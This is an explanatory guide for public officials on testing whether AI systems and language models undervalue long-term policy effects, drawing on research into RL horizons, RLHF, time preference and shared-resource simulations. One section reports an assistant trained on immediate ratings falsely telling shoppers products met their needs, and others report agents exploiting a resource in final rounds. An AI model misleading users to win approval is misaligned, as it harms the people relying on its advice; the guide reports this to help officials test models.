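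More data may not be enough to make a long horizon workable. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. Every method failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks. Making the network up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem either.

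Park and colleagues blame the way many of these methods learn. The system estimates the value of one step partly from its own estimate for the next, so errors pass along the chain of estimates. One remedy is to add up the recorded rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate. They tested this on a problem that, like a combination lock, required a sequence of correct choices, from 256 to 4,096 in a row. As the sequence got longer, a system that added up rewards over 64 steps at a time held up better than one that went step by step. Both used a discount factor of 1, so the final reward kept its full weight. Engineers can therefore sometimes shorten the chain of estimates without removing later years from the objective. Officials can ask whether they tried this.

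A short horizon also does less harm when the system can correct itself. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) looks six steps ahead in simulated control tasks, then observes what happened and plans again. Looking further ahead did not consistently improve results, because prediction errors compounded. Replanning suits a subsidy that a ministry resets every spring, but it can't reverse the damage once an aquifer has run dry.

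### Records that stop too early

Even a system that does not discount the future cannot learn from outcomes missing from its data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, shows this with small constructed problems.

In one task, a greedy action earns 1 point at each step and a patient action earns nothing, but taking the greedy action even once brings a large penalty at the end. Suppose there are ten steps and a 25-point penalty comes after the last one. Always choosing the greedy action gives a total of −15, while always choosing the patient action gives 0. If the system counts only the first ten steps, it misses the penalty and rates the greedy rule higher, at 10 points to 0.

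In another, the two options produce identical records until after the recording window closes, so a system that sees only those records cannot determine which option is better, even with unlimited data. These proofs show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real policy records. The conditions are easy to recognise, however. If an agency records only whether a refugee has a job after 90 days, no analysis of those records alone can show which city leads to lasting work.

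Longer records can mislead too, because recent policies contribute only early outcomes. Suppose the farming region has started one programme like A and one like B every January for 20 years, each with the effects assumed earlier. The oldest pair has 20 years of results and the newest has one. That makes 210 yearly results for each type, but only 55 come from a programme's 11th year or later.

| | A: pumping and fertiliser | B: soil and water conservation |
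|---|---|---|
| Average yearly effect in the records (€ million) | +6.3 | +3.4 |
| Average yearly effect over 40 years (€ million) | −0.5 | +4.6 |

A recommender that learned from the simple averages would choose A, even though every figure in the records is correct. Listing the results by programme age would reveal the problem, because A's effect turns negative in year 11. But only ten programmes of each type have reached that age, only one has reached year 20, and none has gone further. Results from the oldest programmes may also be a poor guide to new ones if pumps or rainfall have changed since they began.

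An official should therefore ask for the number of cases at each age, and check that the database does not record a zero for any result that is not yet known. Statisticians can try to predict the missing outcomes from early ones, but those predictions need to be tested separately.

### Ratings given before the consequences

A language model usually has no discount factor for policy effects that an official could look up. Its developers shape its answers partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters choose between two answers and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Raters usually choose right after reading, so they have to guess how the advice would turn out, and a persuasive answer can distort that guess.

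In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show raters the consequences before they give a rating. Their main experiment used a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper then bought one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

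They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024. In one version, the rater judged each conversation immediately, while in the other it was first given a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, so no people took part in the training.

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose as training went on, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three products had. The assistant claimed that two of them did, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did.

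Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the two versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

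People were about equally pleased with both assistants at first, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have missed the difference. The method works because the assistant can influence what a rater expects but not the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, since its errors do not depend on what the assistant said. But the simulation has to run long enough. If it ended in year 5, a model would get no credit for warning about dry wells in year 11.

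This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, but weak evidence that they make policy advice short-termist. The assistant made a false statement about a product, which the buyer could check on delivery, and nobody had to weigh a gain this year against a loss in 2050. Liang and colleagues also accept that one simple simulated outcome may not be enough when causes unfold in several stages over a long period, as they do in most public policies. Early ratings remove a chance to correct bad long-term advice, but they don't determine whether the advice favors the short or the long term, since a rater may immediately prefer an answer that discusses 2050 at length.

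Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument about personal advice in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that companies train language models mainly for approval in the next reply, because the later effects of a conversation are hard to observe and turn into a training signal. For example, a user may keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be reasonable each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately will not penalise that delay.

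They want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The training signal that needs the fewest resources would score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being. One that needs more would use a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out. The one that needs the most would compare whole conversations by later results, such as how much the user regrets a decision.

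Critics could object that such follow-up is noisy and invades privacy, or that it invites developers to impose their own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-up should be voluntary and minimal, and that users should be able to overrule the advice. They offer an argument and a research agenda but don't test a model trained this way. Their proposal also applies only partly to public policy, because they suggest asking people again after days or weeks, while the effects of a water policy may take decades to appear. The model will be out of use by then, so its developers would have to train it on forecasts or on the results of old policies.

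### When the two farm programmes change places

The effect of a cut-off is easiest to see without any discounting. The table adds up the changes in farm income from the two programmes, in millions of euros, for different end dates.

| Years counted | A: pumping and fertiliser | B: soil and water conservation | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 7 | A by 43 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | A by 68 |
| 17 | 72 | 67 | A by 5 |
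| 18 | 68 | 72 | B by 4 |
| 25 | 40 | 107 | B by 67 |
| 40 | −20 | 182 | B by 202 |

B is ahead from year 18 onwards. An official who extended the period from five years to ten would have become more confident in A, because A's lead is largest in year 10. One modest extension is therefore a poor test. The end date has to fall after the slow effects begin, so in this case the official would need to ask the hydrologist when the wells will need deepening.

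### How to extend the cut-offs

The official starts by finding every place where time runs out.

| Where to look | What to find | How to extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or spreadsheet | The last year included in the total | Try 10, 20 and 40 years |
| Learning system | The discount factor and the length of a step | Convert to a yearly factor and raise it towards 1 |
| Records | The number of cases at each age | Report each age separately and mark missing years as unknown |
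| Outcome measure | When someone took the measurement | Use later measurements for older cases |
| Language model | The latest year the answer considers | Ask for a ranking over a longer period |

The official should extend each cut-off alone and then all of them together, because one cut-off can hide the effect of another. If the region counts all 40 years but keeps a yearly factor of 0.9, A still leads by 47 to 30. If it also raises the factor to 0.99, B leads by 146 to 1.

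Engineers who need a low discount factor for training can keep it, as long as they score the resulting options with the higher factor over the full period. Jiang and colleagues' distinction between guidance and evaluation allows this. However, a search that uses the low factor may never produce an option like B, so the official should add a few slow-acting options by hand.

The next step is to record the year in which the ranking changes and see how much it depends on the forecast. If A's yearly loss after year 10 were €1 million instead of €4 million, B would take the lead in year 22 instead of year 18. Even if A produced a gain after year 10, B would still overtake it within 40 years as long as that gain was less than about €2.7 million a year. The region therefore needs only good reason to think that A's late effect will fall below that level, not a precise forecast.

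If the ranking never changes, the early winner may really be better. As in the objective-swap test, the official should first check that the simulation can show the harm, in this case that groundwater falls when farmers pump more.

Two papers address when to stop extending the horizon. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) cites a proof that extending it past a certain point cannot improve a learned decision rule. For energy storage, *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a price forecast as long enough if the best plan for the period being decided, such as the next 24 hours, stays the best no matter what prices are after the forecast ends.

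Few public policies could meet that standard, since almost anything might happen after year 40. A looser standard is still useful. The region can stop at year 40 unless someone can explain how A would overturn B's lead after that. A would have to earn €202 million more than B in later years, after three decades of earning €9 million a year less.

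## Test a language model that was given no objective

A language model has no written objective or discount factor, so an official has to use its answers to infer what it favours.

The experiments so far don't show that language models simply favor growth and quick results. When a researcher listed a policy's harms in the question, models from 2024 and 2025 rated the policy down far more for pollution or inequality than for slower growth. In tests with sums of money, some models were more willing to wait than people are. But in both kinds of test, the researchers told the model about every consequence. A ministry that asks for advice usually wants the model to work out the consequences itself, and there is less evidence on how models do that, with more mixed results.

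### Ratings of policies with stated consequences

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use to measure how much each feature of a choice matters to people. The researcher writes many versions of the same choice, varies several features independently, and calculates each feature's effect from the ratings.

In this case the model played a minister or central bank governor who had to decide whether to adopt one of five policies, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tax reform. The question included staff projections for seven outcomes, each in a better or a worse version, which makes 128 combinations for each policy and 640 in all. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated each combination 100 times, from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt), for a total of 64,000 ratings. The last column shows how the average score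 changed when the worse version replaced the better one.

| Outcome | Better version | Worse version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower | Higher | −15.9 |
| Environment | Emissions and local pollution fall | Both rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | Falls by 2 points | Rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial stability | System stays stable | Bank stress becomes more likely | −12.7 |
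| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 2 points above forecast | 0.5 points above forecast | −2.9 |

A policy therefore lost about five times as many points for pollution as for slower growth. Chupilkin put the stimulus question to four more models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Environmental harm mattered more than growth in all of them, but the size of the effect varied widely. GPT-4o deducted 22.6 points for environmental harm, while Claude 3.5 Haiku deducted 6.8.

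The comparison somewhat understates the effect of growth, because both versions of the growth figure were good news and they differed by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3 for inflation. The effects per percentage point were similar, with the score moving by about 2.0 for growth and 2.4 for inflation. If the response were proportional, a swing in growth from 2 points above forecast to 2 points below would move the score by about 8. That is still little more than half the effect of the swing in inequality, so the finding probably holds in a weaker form.

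A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't separate early effects from late ones. Every projection covered two years, so the pollution was an early harm. Unemployment, which had the largest weight, is one of the earliest and easiest outcomes to count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took off 41.7 points for high unemployment and 10.4 for environmental harm. An adviser with those weights could easily prefer a scheme that creates jobs by next summer to one that protects an aquifer.

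Finally, the question told the model about the pollution, so the experiment shows how much a model marks a policy down for a harm it has just read about. It doesn't show whether the model would have thought of the harm unprompted. Testing that with Programme A would mean asking the model whether to subsidise pumps without giving it the hydrologist's forecast.

All five models are old by October 2026 standards. The experiment is easy to repeat because each answer is a single number, so an official can run it on the model the department uses.

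### Money now or money later

Tests of patience do isolate timing. The tester offers a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and works out from many such choices how quickly a delay reduces the value of money. Psychologists often describe people's choices with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and V is what the delayed amount is worth today. A larger k means less patience.

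In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test of this kind. They reported a k of about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for language models, which is three to eight times lower. The table applies these values to $100.

| | k | Worth of $100 in 180 days | Worth of $100 in 10 years, if the formula still held |
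|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | $30 | $2 |
| Models, at three times lower | 0.0043 | $56 | $6 |
| Models, at eight times lower | 0.0016 | $78 | $15 |

The models look patient compared with people who fill in questionnaires, but not by the standards of public policy. The last column applies the formula to delays far longer than the weeks and months that the test covers, so it is not a forecast of how a model would behave. If the formula held, even the most patient models would give a benefit ten years away less than half the weight that a yearly discount factor of 0.9 gives it.

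The choices were also less coherent than a single k suggests. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some versions added a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was presented first. Of the 30 models they tried, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and models from the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models reached that level using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

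*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, needed *less* extra money for longer waits, like a saver who would accept a smaller total return for locking money away for five years than for one. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the usual pattern of needing more money for a longer wait.

Newer and larger models seem to do better. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide range of models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Its patience test produces a score for the model's preference and two more for judging whether that preference is meaningful. The reliability score measures whether the model's choices are consistent with each other, and the competency score measures whether it can do the same kind of task when there is one clear goal. The vast majority of recent models scored high on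 both across the tests. Rewording the patience test in 36 ways hardly changed the result.

An official can use the competency score too. Before asking a model to choose between the two farm programmes, the official can give it the income table and ask which programme earns more over 40 years. If the model doesn't answer B, it has got the arithmetic wrong, and its choice between the programmes should not be treated as evidence of how it weighs the future.

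A model that answers consistently when a question is reworded may still answer differently when the options are rearranged. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred an option. The ranking usually stayed the same, and flipped only when the model was close to indifferent. The study tested preferences about risk rather than time, but close decisions are common in policy, and a ministry is most likely to want advice on them.

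### Why patience about money may not carry over

Suppose a model turns down $80 today for $100 in six months. Waiting earns 25% in half a year, far more than a savings account would, so the choice may reflect financial competence more than concern for the future. Tak and colleagues' results fit this reading, since models that reasoned step by step before choosing between gambles mostly picked the one with the highest expected payout. A model can't use a savings rate in the same way to decide how much preserving a wetland for future years is worth.

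The money tests also leave out most of what makes policy hard. They state both payments and treat them as certain, and the same person receives whichever one is chosen. Under Programme A, today's farmers get the income, but whoever farms there in year 15 is left with dry wells, and a model has to identify that harm before it can weigh it against the income. A single choice also reveals little about how a model would manage a shared resource over many turns, which has to be tested with a simulation.

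Wording can also change a model's time preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts encouraging a focus on the future with ones encouraging a focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when prompted to focus on the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues got a similar effect without changing the prompt, by altering the numbers inside Qwen3-4B as it ran. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by up to about 3.4. In free text, the model's answers shifted from dealing with emergencies to planning strategy.

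This looks like good news for officials, who could simply tell the model to think about the long term. There is a catch.

### Asking for the long-term view

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how giving the long term more weight affects a model's political judgements. The researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then had four models vote on the voters' behalf in two ways.

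As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. The researchers then combined the estimates with a weight α on the short term:

value of a vote = α × short-term estimate + (1 − α) × long-term estimate

Suppose the model rates a voter's outcome with a universal pension at 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term, and the outcome without one at 50 and 60. The trustee votes yes if α is above one half and no if it is below. A second version of the method used estimates for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

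Some of the proposals had strong expert support, such as requiring vaccination for school or limiting carbon emissions. When most of the weight was on the long term, the models' votes moved closer to the experts' views. Averaged across the models, support for limiting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

On contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage, the models voted in line with the opinions they gave when asked for their own view more often as long-term trustees than as delegates. Claude Sonnet's rate of agreement rose from 57% as a delegate to 72% as a trustee, and GPT-4o's rose from 63% to 83%. The rates for the two smaller models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, also rose by more than ten percentage points.

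These two findings may be the same effect. On every question with an expert consensus, each model's own opinion already agreed with the experts. If long-term weighting simply pulls votes towards the model's opinion, that would explain both the agreement with experts on vaccines and the apparent bias on immigration. Testing this would require questions on which the experts agree but the model's default opinion is wrong.

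A likely explanation is that the model supplies the long-term estimates, even though the researcher sets α. A biography that describes someone as a conservative farmer helps the model predict that person's vote, but it contains nothing about how immigration will affect the farmer in year 25. The model has to base that estimate on its existing assumptions.

The shift was also uneven. On contested questions, the share of votes matching the models' opinions rose from 19% to 62% for Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether the trustee votes would have served them better, which Fulay and colleagues list among the study's main limitations.

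An official who adds "consider the long term" to a prompt may get a longer horizon but also more of the model's political leanings. A sensible precaution is to ask the model for the cause and rough date of each long-term effect it predicts. A specialist can check "wells will need deepening after about ten years because pumping exceeds recharge" more easily than "this is better for future generations." It also helps to ask the model for the best long-term case for the option it rejected.

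### What models propose when nobody lists the effects

Open-ended advice is closest to what ministries want, but it is harder to score. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) took ten Chinese research papers on social security and removed the recommendations. They gave the rest of each paper to GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and asked for recommendations. Three experts then ranked the models' proposals and the original ones without knowing who had written which.

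DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine papers out of ten, GPT-4o came last on nine, and the human authors were usually in between. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human authors' paragraphs into bullet points so that the format would not reveal who wrote them. People checked that the meaning survived, but this step may have lowered the human authors' rankings, because condensing can remove the reasons and qualifications that make a proposal convincing.

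The experts' comments are more useful here than the ranking. They rated GPT-4o's proposals slightly ahead on short-term effect and unremarkable on most other things. DeepSeek-R1's proposals did better on systematic design, which included addressing root causes and having good long-term effects, but worse on quick results, cost and risk. This difference between the two models counts against the claim that language models in general are short-termist.

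The experts themselves somewhat favoured early results. From their comments, the researchers listed "short-term effect" as a strength and "slow effect, long cycle" as a weakness. Training a model on such comments would reward quick policies, whatever the model had favoured before.

DeepSeek-R1's advice on pensions for delivery riders shows that a proposal can cover the long term and still omit a cost that comes late. It set out steps for the first two years, for years three to five and for the period after that, which the human authors had not done. It also recommended lower contributions for poorly paid riders and higher pensions for people who contribute for ten years. Its feasibility assessment described the cost as manageable because more people would join and pay in. But a 25-year-old rider pays in for decades before drawing a pension, so the extra income comes well before the extra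 pensions, which the assessment, as Ke and colleagues present it, leaves out. GPT-4o's advice on disabled older people had a more obvious gap, since it proposed wider benefits without saying who would pay for them.

Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and co-authors (2024) asked four chatbots about nine environmental problems. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, according to The University Network's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions*. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* reports that the chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures over radical ones. They stressed what governments should do and played down businesses, investors and social justice. They also largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge.

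This caution is not in itself evidence of short-termism. A small carbon tax that rises every year for 40 years is incremental but has a very long horizon, while an immediate ban on a pesticide is radical but may pay off by the next harvest. The neglect of social justice is more relevant, because it suggests that models may not mention unequal effects unless someone asks. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven warns that people who accept such text uncritically may reinforce ineffective efforts. That worry is reasonable, though it is based on models that are now three years old.

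Advice from a model given no objective can also change from one run to the next. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), language models ranked households for homelessness services. Two runs of the same model could rank the same households very differently, and the rankings bore almost no relation to the scoring systems that officials use. The models were inconsistent when the researchers did not give them explicit information about each household's risk. If one official gets an answer that mentions falling groundwater, that is therefore weak evidence that the next official's answer will mention it too.

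### The open-versus-supplied test

Chupilkin supplied a list of harms and measured the response, while Ke and colleagues had experts judge answers written without one. Neither experiment asked the same question with and without the list, which an official can do in a few hours. Comparing the answers shows whether a model leaves out an effect and whether the omission changes its advice.

The official starts by writing a checklist of late and unequal effects, with help from a specialist and before seeing any answers. It should include effects that count against each option, so that it doesn't become a case for one side. For the two farm programmes it might read:

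- Groundwater falls under A, and wells need deepening after about year 10.
- Nitrate from A's extra fertiliser reaches drinking water.
- Small farms can't afford the deeper wells.
- B lowers income in the first three years, which hurts farms without savings.

The open question comes next. It should describe the programmes and ask for a recommendation with reasons, without using words like "sustainable" or "long-term". Even calling B "soil and water conservation" gives a hint, so at least one wording should say instead that B pays farmers to change how they till and irrigate. Each run should be a new conversation, with A named first in half of the runs and B first in the other half. The tone should stay neutral, because Tak and colleagues found that telling a model to feel mild fear stopped it from gambling at all.

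For each answer, the official records which programme the model recommended and scores every item on the checklist. An item gets 0 if it is missing, 1 if the answer only mentions it, and 2 if the answer gives a rough date or size and uses it in the decision. A mention alone scores lower because a model can add a line about "environmental considerations" to almost any recommendation without using them in the decision.

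The official then repeats all the runs with the checklist and its figures added to the question. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Open question | Effects supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recommending A | 31 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Answers mentioning falling groundwater | 22 of 40 | Supplied |
| Answers giving it a date or size and using it | 3 of 40 | Supplied |
| Answers mentioning small farms | 4 of 40 | Supplied |

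More than half of the open answers mentioned groundwater, so an official who read one or two might have been satisfied. But hardly any used it, and the number of answers recommending A fell from 31 to 12 when the model had the figures. That is a drop of 47.5 percentage points, whereas with 40 runs of each kind, a gap of up to about 22 points could easily be chance.

Other combinations call for different responses.

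| In open answers | When the effects are supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effects missing | Advice changes | The model left out something that matters to its own advice |
| Effects missing | Advice stays the same | The effects are too small to matter, or the model gives them little weight |
| Effects mentioned | Advice changes | The model lacked the figures or had underestimated them |
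| Effects mentioned and used | Advice stays the same | The model had probably taken them into account already |

When the advice stays the same, increasing the supplied harm helps distinguish the explanations. If the model still recommends A when the wells cost ten times as much to deepen, it is giving the harm very little weight.

The official should check whether the advice changed only because the list of harms looked like a hint about the answer they wanted. One control is to supply an equally long list of late effects that favour A, such as a new dam that refills the aquifer in year 12. If the model moves just as far towards A, it is responding to whatever the official emphasises. Another control is to supply the harms and add that the ministry has no preferred option.

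The official can also measure how much timing matters, which Chupilkin's experiment could not do. To do this, the official describes the same loss each time, say €40 million to replace failed wells, and changes only the date. Suppose the model rates the programme from 0 to 100, and the loss lowers the rating by 15 points if it comes in year 2 and by 5 points if it comes in year 20. The loss then counts a third as much when it comes 18 years later, which implies a yearly discount factor of about 0.94. The region can compare that with the factor it would defend in public.

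The test should also include two or three staff economists who haven't seen the checklist. They can answer the open question, and someone else can score their memos the same way. If they leave out the small farms as often as the model does, the department has found a fault in its own advice as well.

This test gives the official a list of effects that the model tends to leave out. The official can routinely include those effects in later questions and note in the file which ones they supplied, so that nobody later assumes the model produced them unprompted. The test does not show whether the effects a model mentions are real or whether it predicts their size correctly. Checking that requires past policies with known results.

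## Run the policy forward in a simulation

A language model can mention falling groundwater and still misjudge how fast it will fall. A simulation calculates the policy's effects year by year, with the amount farmers pump in one year limiting what they can pump in the next. An official can enter the recommended policy and see what happens, or have the language model manage the simulated resource and see how long it lasts.

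### What the simulation has to contain

Many simulations could never show a late failure. Suppose a spreadsheet for Programme A multiplies the irrigated area by the income per hectare. A will look good however many years the simulation covers, because the spreadsheet doesn't include any resource that can run out.

The spreadsheet lacks a *stock*, an amount that carries over from one year to the next, such as fish, groundwater or public debt. Suppose the region's aquifer holds 200 million cubic metres above the intakes of the existing wells, and rain has so far replaced whatever farmers pumped. Programme A adds 20 million cubic metres of pumping a year. After ten years the water level has fallen to the intakes and farmers have to dig deeper. Farm income shows no sign of the decline before then, but the simulated aquifer has lost half of that water by year 5.

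The simulation also needs to include delays. Nitrate might take eight years to travel from a field to a drinking-water well. If the region ends the fertiliser subsidy when the first bad sample appears in year 8, nitrate already on its way will keep polluting the well until year 16. If the simulation leaves out this delay, waiting for a bad sample looks safe.

The simulation also needs shocks, because assuming average weather every year makes the test too easy. If a drought in the first few years reduces the rain reaching the aquifer by 60 million cubic metres, the water level falls to the intakes in year 7 instead of year 10.

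Finally, the simulation has to run well past the expected reversal. When the recommender manages the resource, it is best not to tell it the end date. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran twelve-round games in which one agent could take whatever the others left. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs where the resource lasted to the end, that agent took little in the early rounds and a large share in the final one.

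### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for twelve months. In the main scenario, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good.

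If the five agents catch 50 tons from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the sustainable catch is 10 tons each. Catching 12 tons each sounds only slightly greedier, but it leaves 40 tons, which double to only 80.

| Month | Total caught so far at 10 tons each | Total caught so far at 12 tons each | Fish in the lake next month at 12 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
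| 2 | 100 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 160 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| 12 | 600 | 160 | 0 |

Anyone who compared the two catches at the end of month 3 would still put the heavier fishing first.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two scenarios with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories. GPT-4o did best, but its agents sustained the resource for all twelve months in only 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo. With most of the other models, the resource collapsed within two months.

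Poor foresight seems to explain much of this. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also lasted longer in the simulation. Talking helped the stronger models, whose overuse rose by about 22% without the monthly discussion.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource would shrink next month. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "What if everybody did that?" is a test of whether an action is acceptable. Average survival rose by about four months, excluding cases that already lasted the full year. However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount as a number, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement came from the moral question,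 the number or both. An official who borrows the question should therefore also supply the aquifer's yearly recharge.

In a further test, a newcomer joined after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of GPT-4o runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. A simulation of a pumping limit should likewise include a few farms that ignore it.

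### What the replication added

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake scenario, with three runs for each of the original models. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted all twelve months in every run, as did DeepSeek-V3, which was new to the test. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and every Llama, Mistral and Qwen model tested collapsed after one or two months. GPT-4o's perfect record is consistent with its earlier 53.3%, because that figure also included the pasture and river scenarios, where the models did worse.

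The five GPT-4o-mini agents each took exactly 20 tons in the first month, which divided all the fish in the lake equally and left none to breed. When given the "if everyone" sentence, they lasted all twelve months and caught the full sustainable amount. The same sentence did not improve the survival of two older Llama models.

A resource can also survive because people underuse it. Each GPT-4o agent caught about 71 tons over the year when 120 was possible, so the lake lasted partly because the agents left so many fish in it. A ministry could similarly preserve an aquifer by banning all pumping, so it should consider how much people got from the resource as well as whether it survived.

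Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the problem, in which the agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house before it became unlivable, rather than catch fish. The mathematics was the same, but this time nine of the eleven models, including GPT-4o-mini, lasted at least eleven months. A model's success may therefore depend on how the researcher describes the resource, so it is worth running the same equations with a second description.

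### Newer models and scarcer resources

Experiments from 2026 suggest that newer models can manage a plentiful resource but often fail when it becomes scarce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models on a version of the lake in which each of five agents needs 7 tons a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings is permanently eliminated. The table gives the share of runs that reached round 12 without losing an agent this way.

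| Lake capacity | Final sustainable catch (35 needed) | All eight models | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 5 of 5 runs |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5% | 0 of 5 runs |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 0 of 5 runs |

When the lake shrinks to 65, the group's needs exceed the sustainable catch by only 2.5 tons. But if the agents keep catching 35, the lake falls from 65 tons to 60, then 50, then 30, and can no longer feed them. GPT-5.4 Mini appears to have done this. Its total catch works out at about 35 tons a round in both the stable lake and the one that shrank to 65, where every run ended after eight rounds. Success there was possible but difficult, because the agents had to save some of the early surplus. The lake that shrinks to 56 cannot feed all five from fishing alone, so failure there is weaker evidence about the models.

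Rehm also let agents write laws and vote on them after seeing a preview of each law's effects. One law removed an agent from the fishery. Voters approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, which the preview did not show. The missing name explains little of the gap, since an immediate removal that named nobody got 15% approval in a follow-up test. Adding a true statement of who would eventually be removed reduced approval of the delayed removal to 32.6%.

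Some of that leniency may be reasonable, because the crisis might never come. But the preview covered only a law's immediate effects. A preview of Programme A with the same limit would show the extra income but not the dry wells.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full. Four copies of a model each had to keep their own electricity supply going, and together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. The prompt warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 preserved the reserve when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When the reserve could replace at most 9.17, all three ran it down, and on average it fell below half its capacity between rounds 5 and 7 of 24.

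The agents could have prevented this by switching off some of their flexible demand. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if their discount factor were 0.95 per round. At 0.9, they would deplete it about as badly as the most wasteful of the three models did.

This is some of the more direct evidence that language models can act as if later rounds matter less than they do. It does not prove that the models discount the future, because an agent that misunderstood how the reserve refills could behave the same way. The agents also could not talk to each other or see past withdrawals, which made restraint harder for them than it would be for a ministry.

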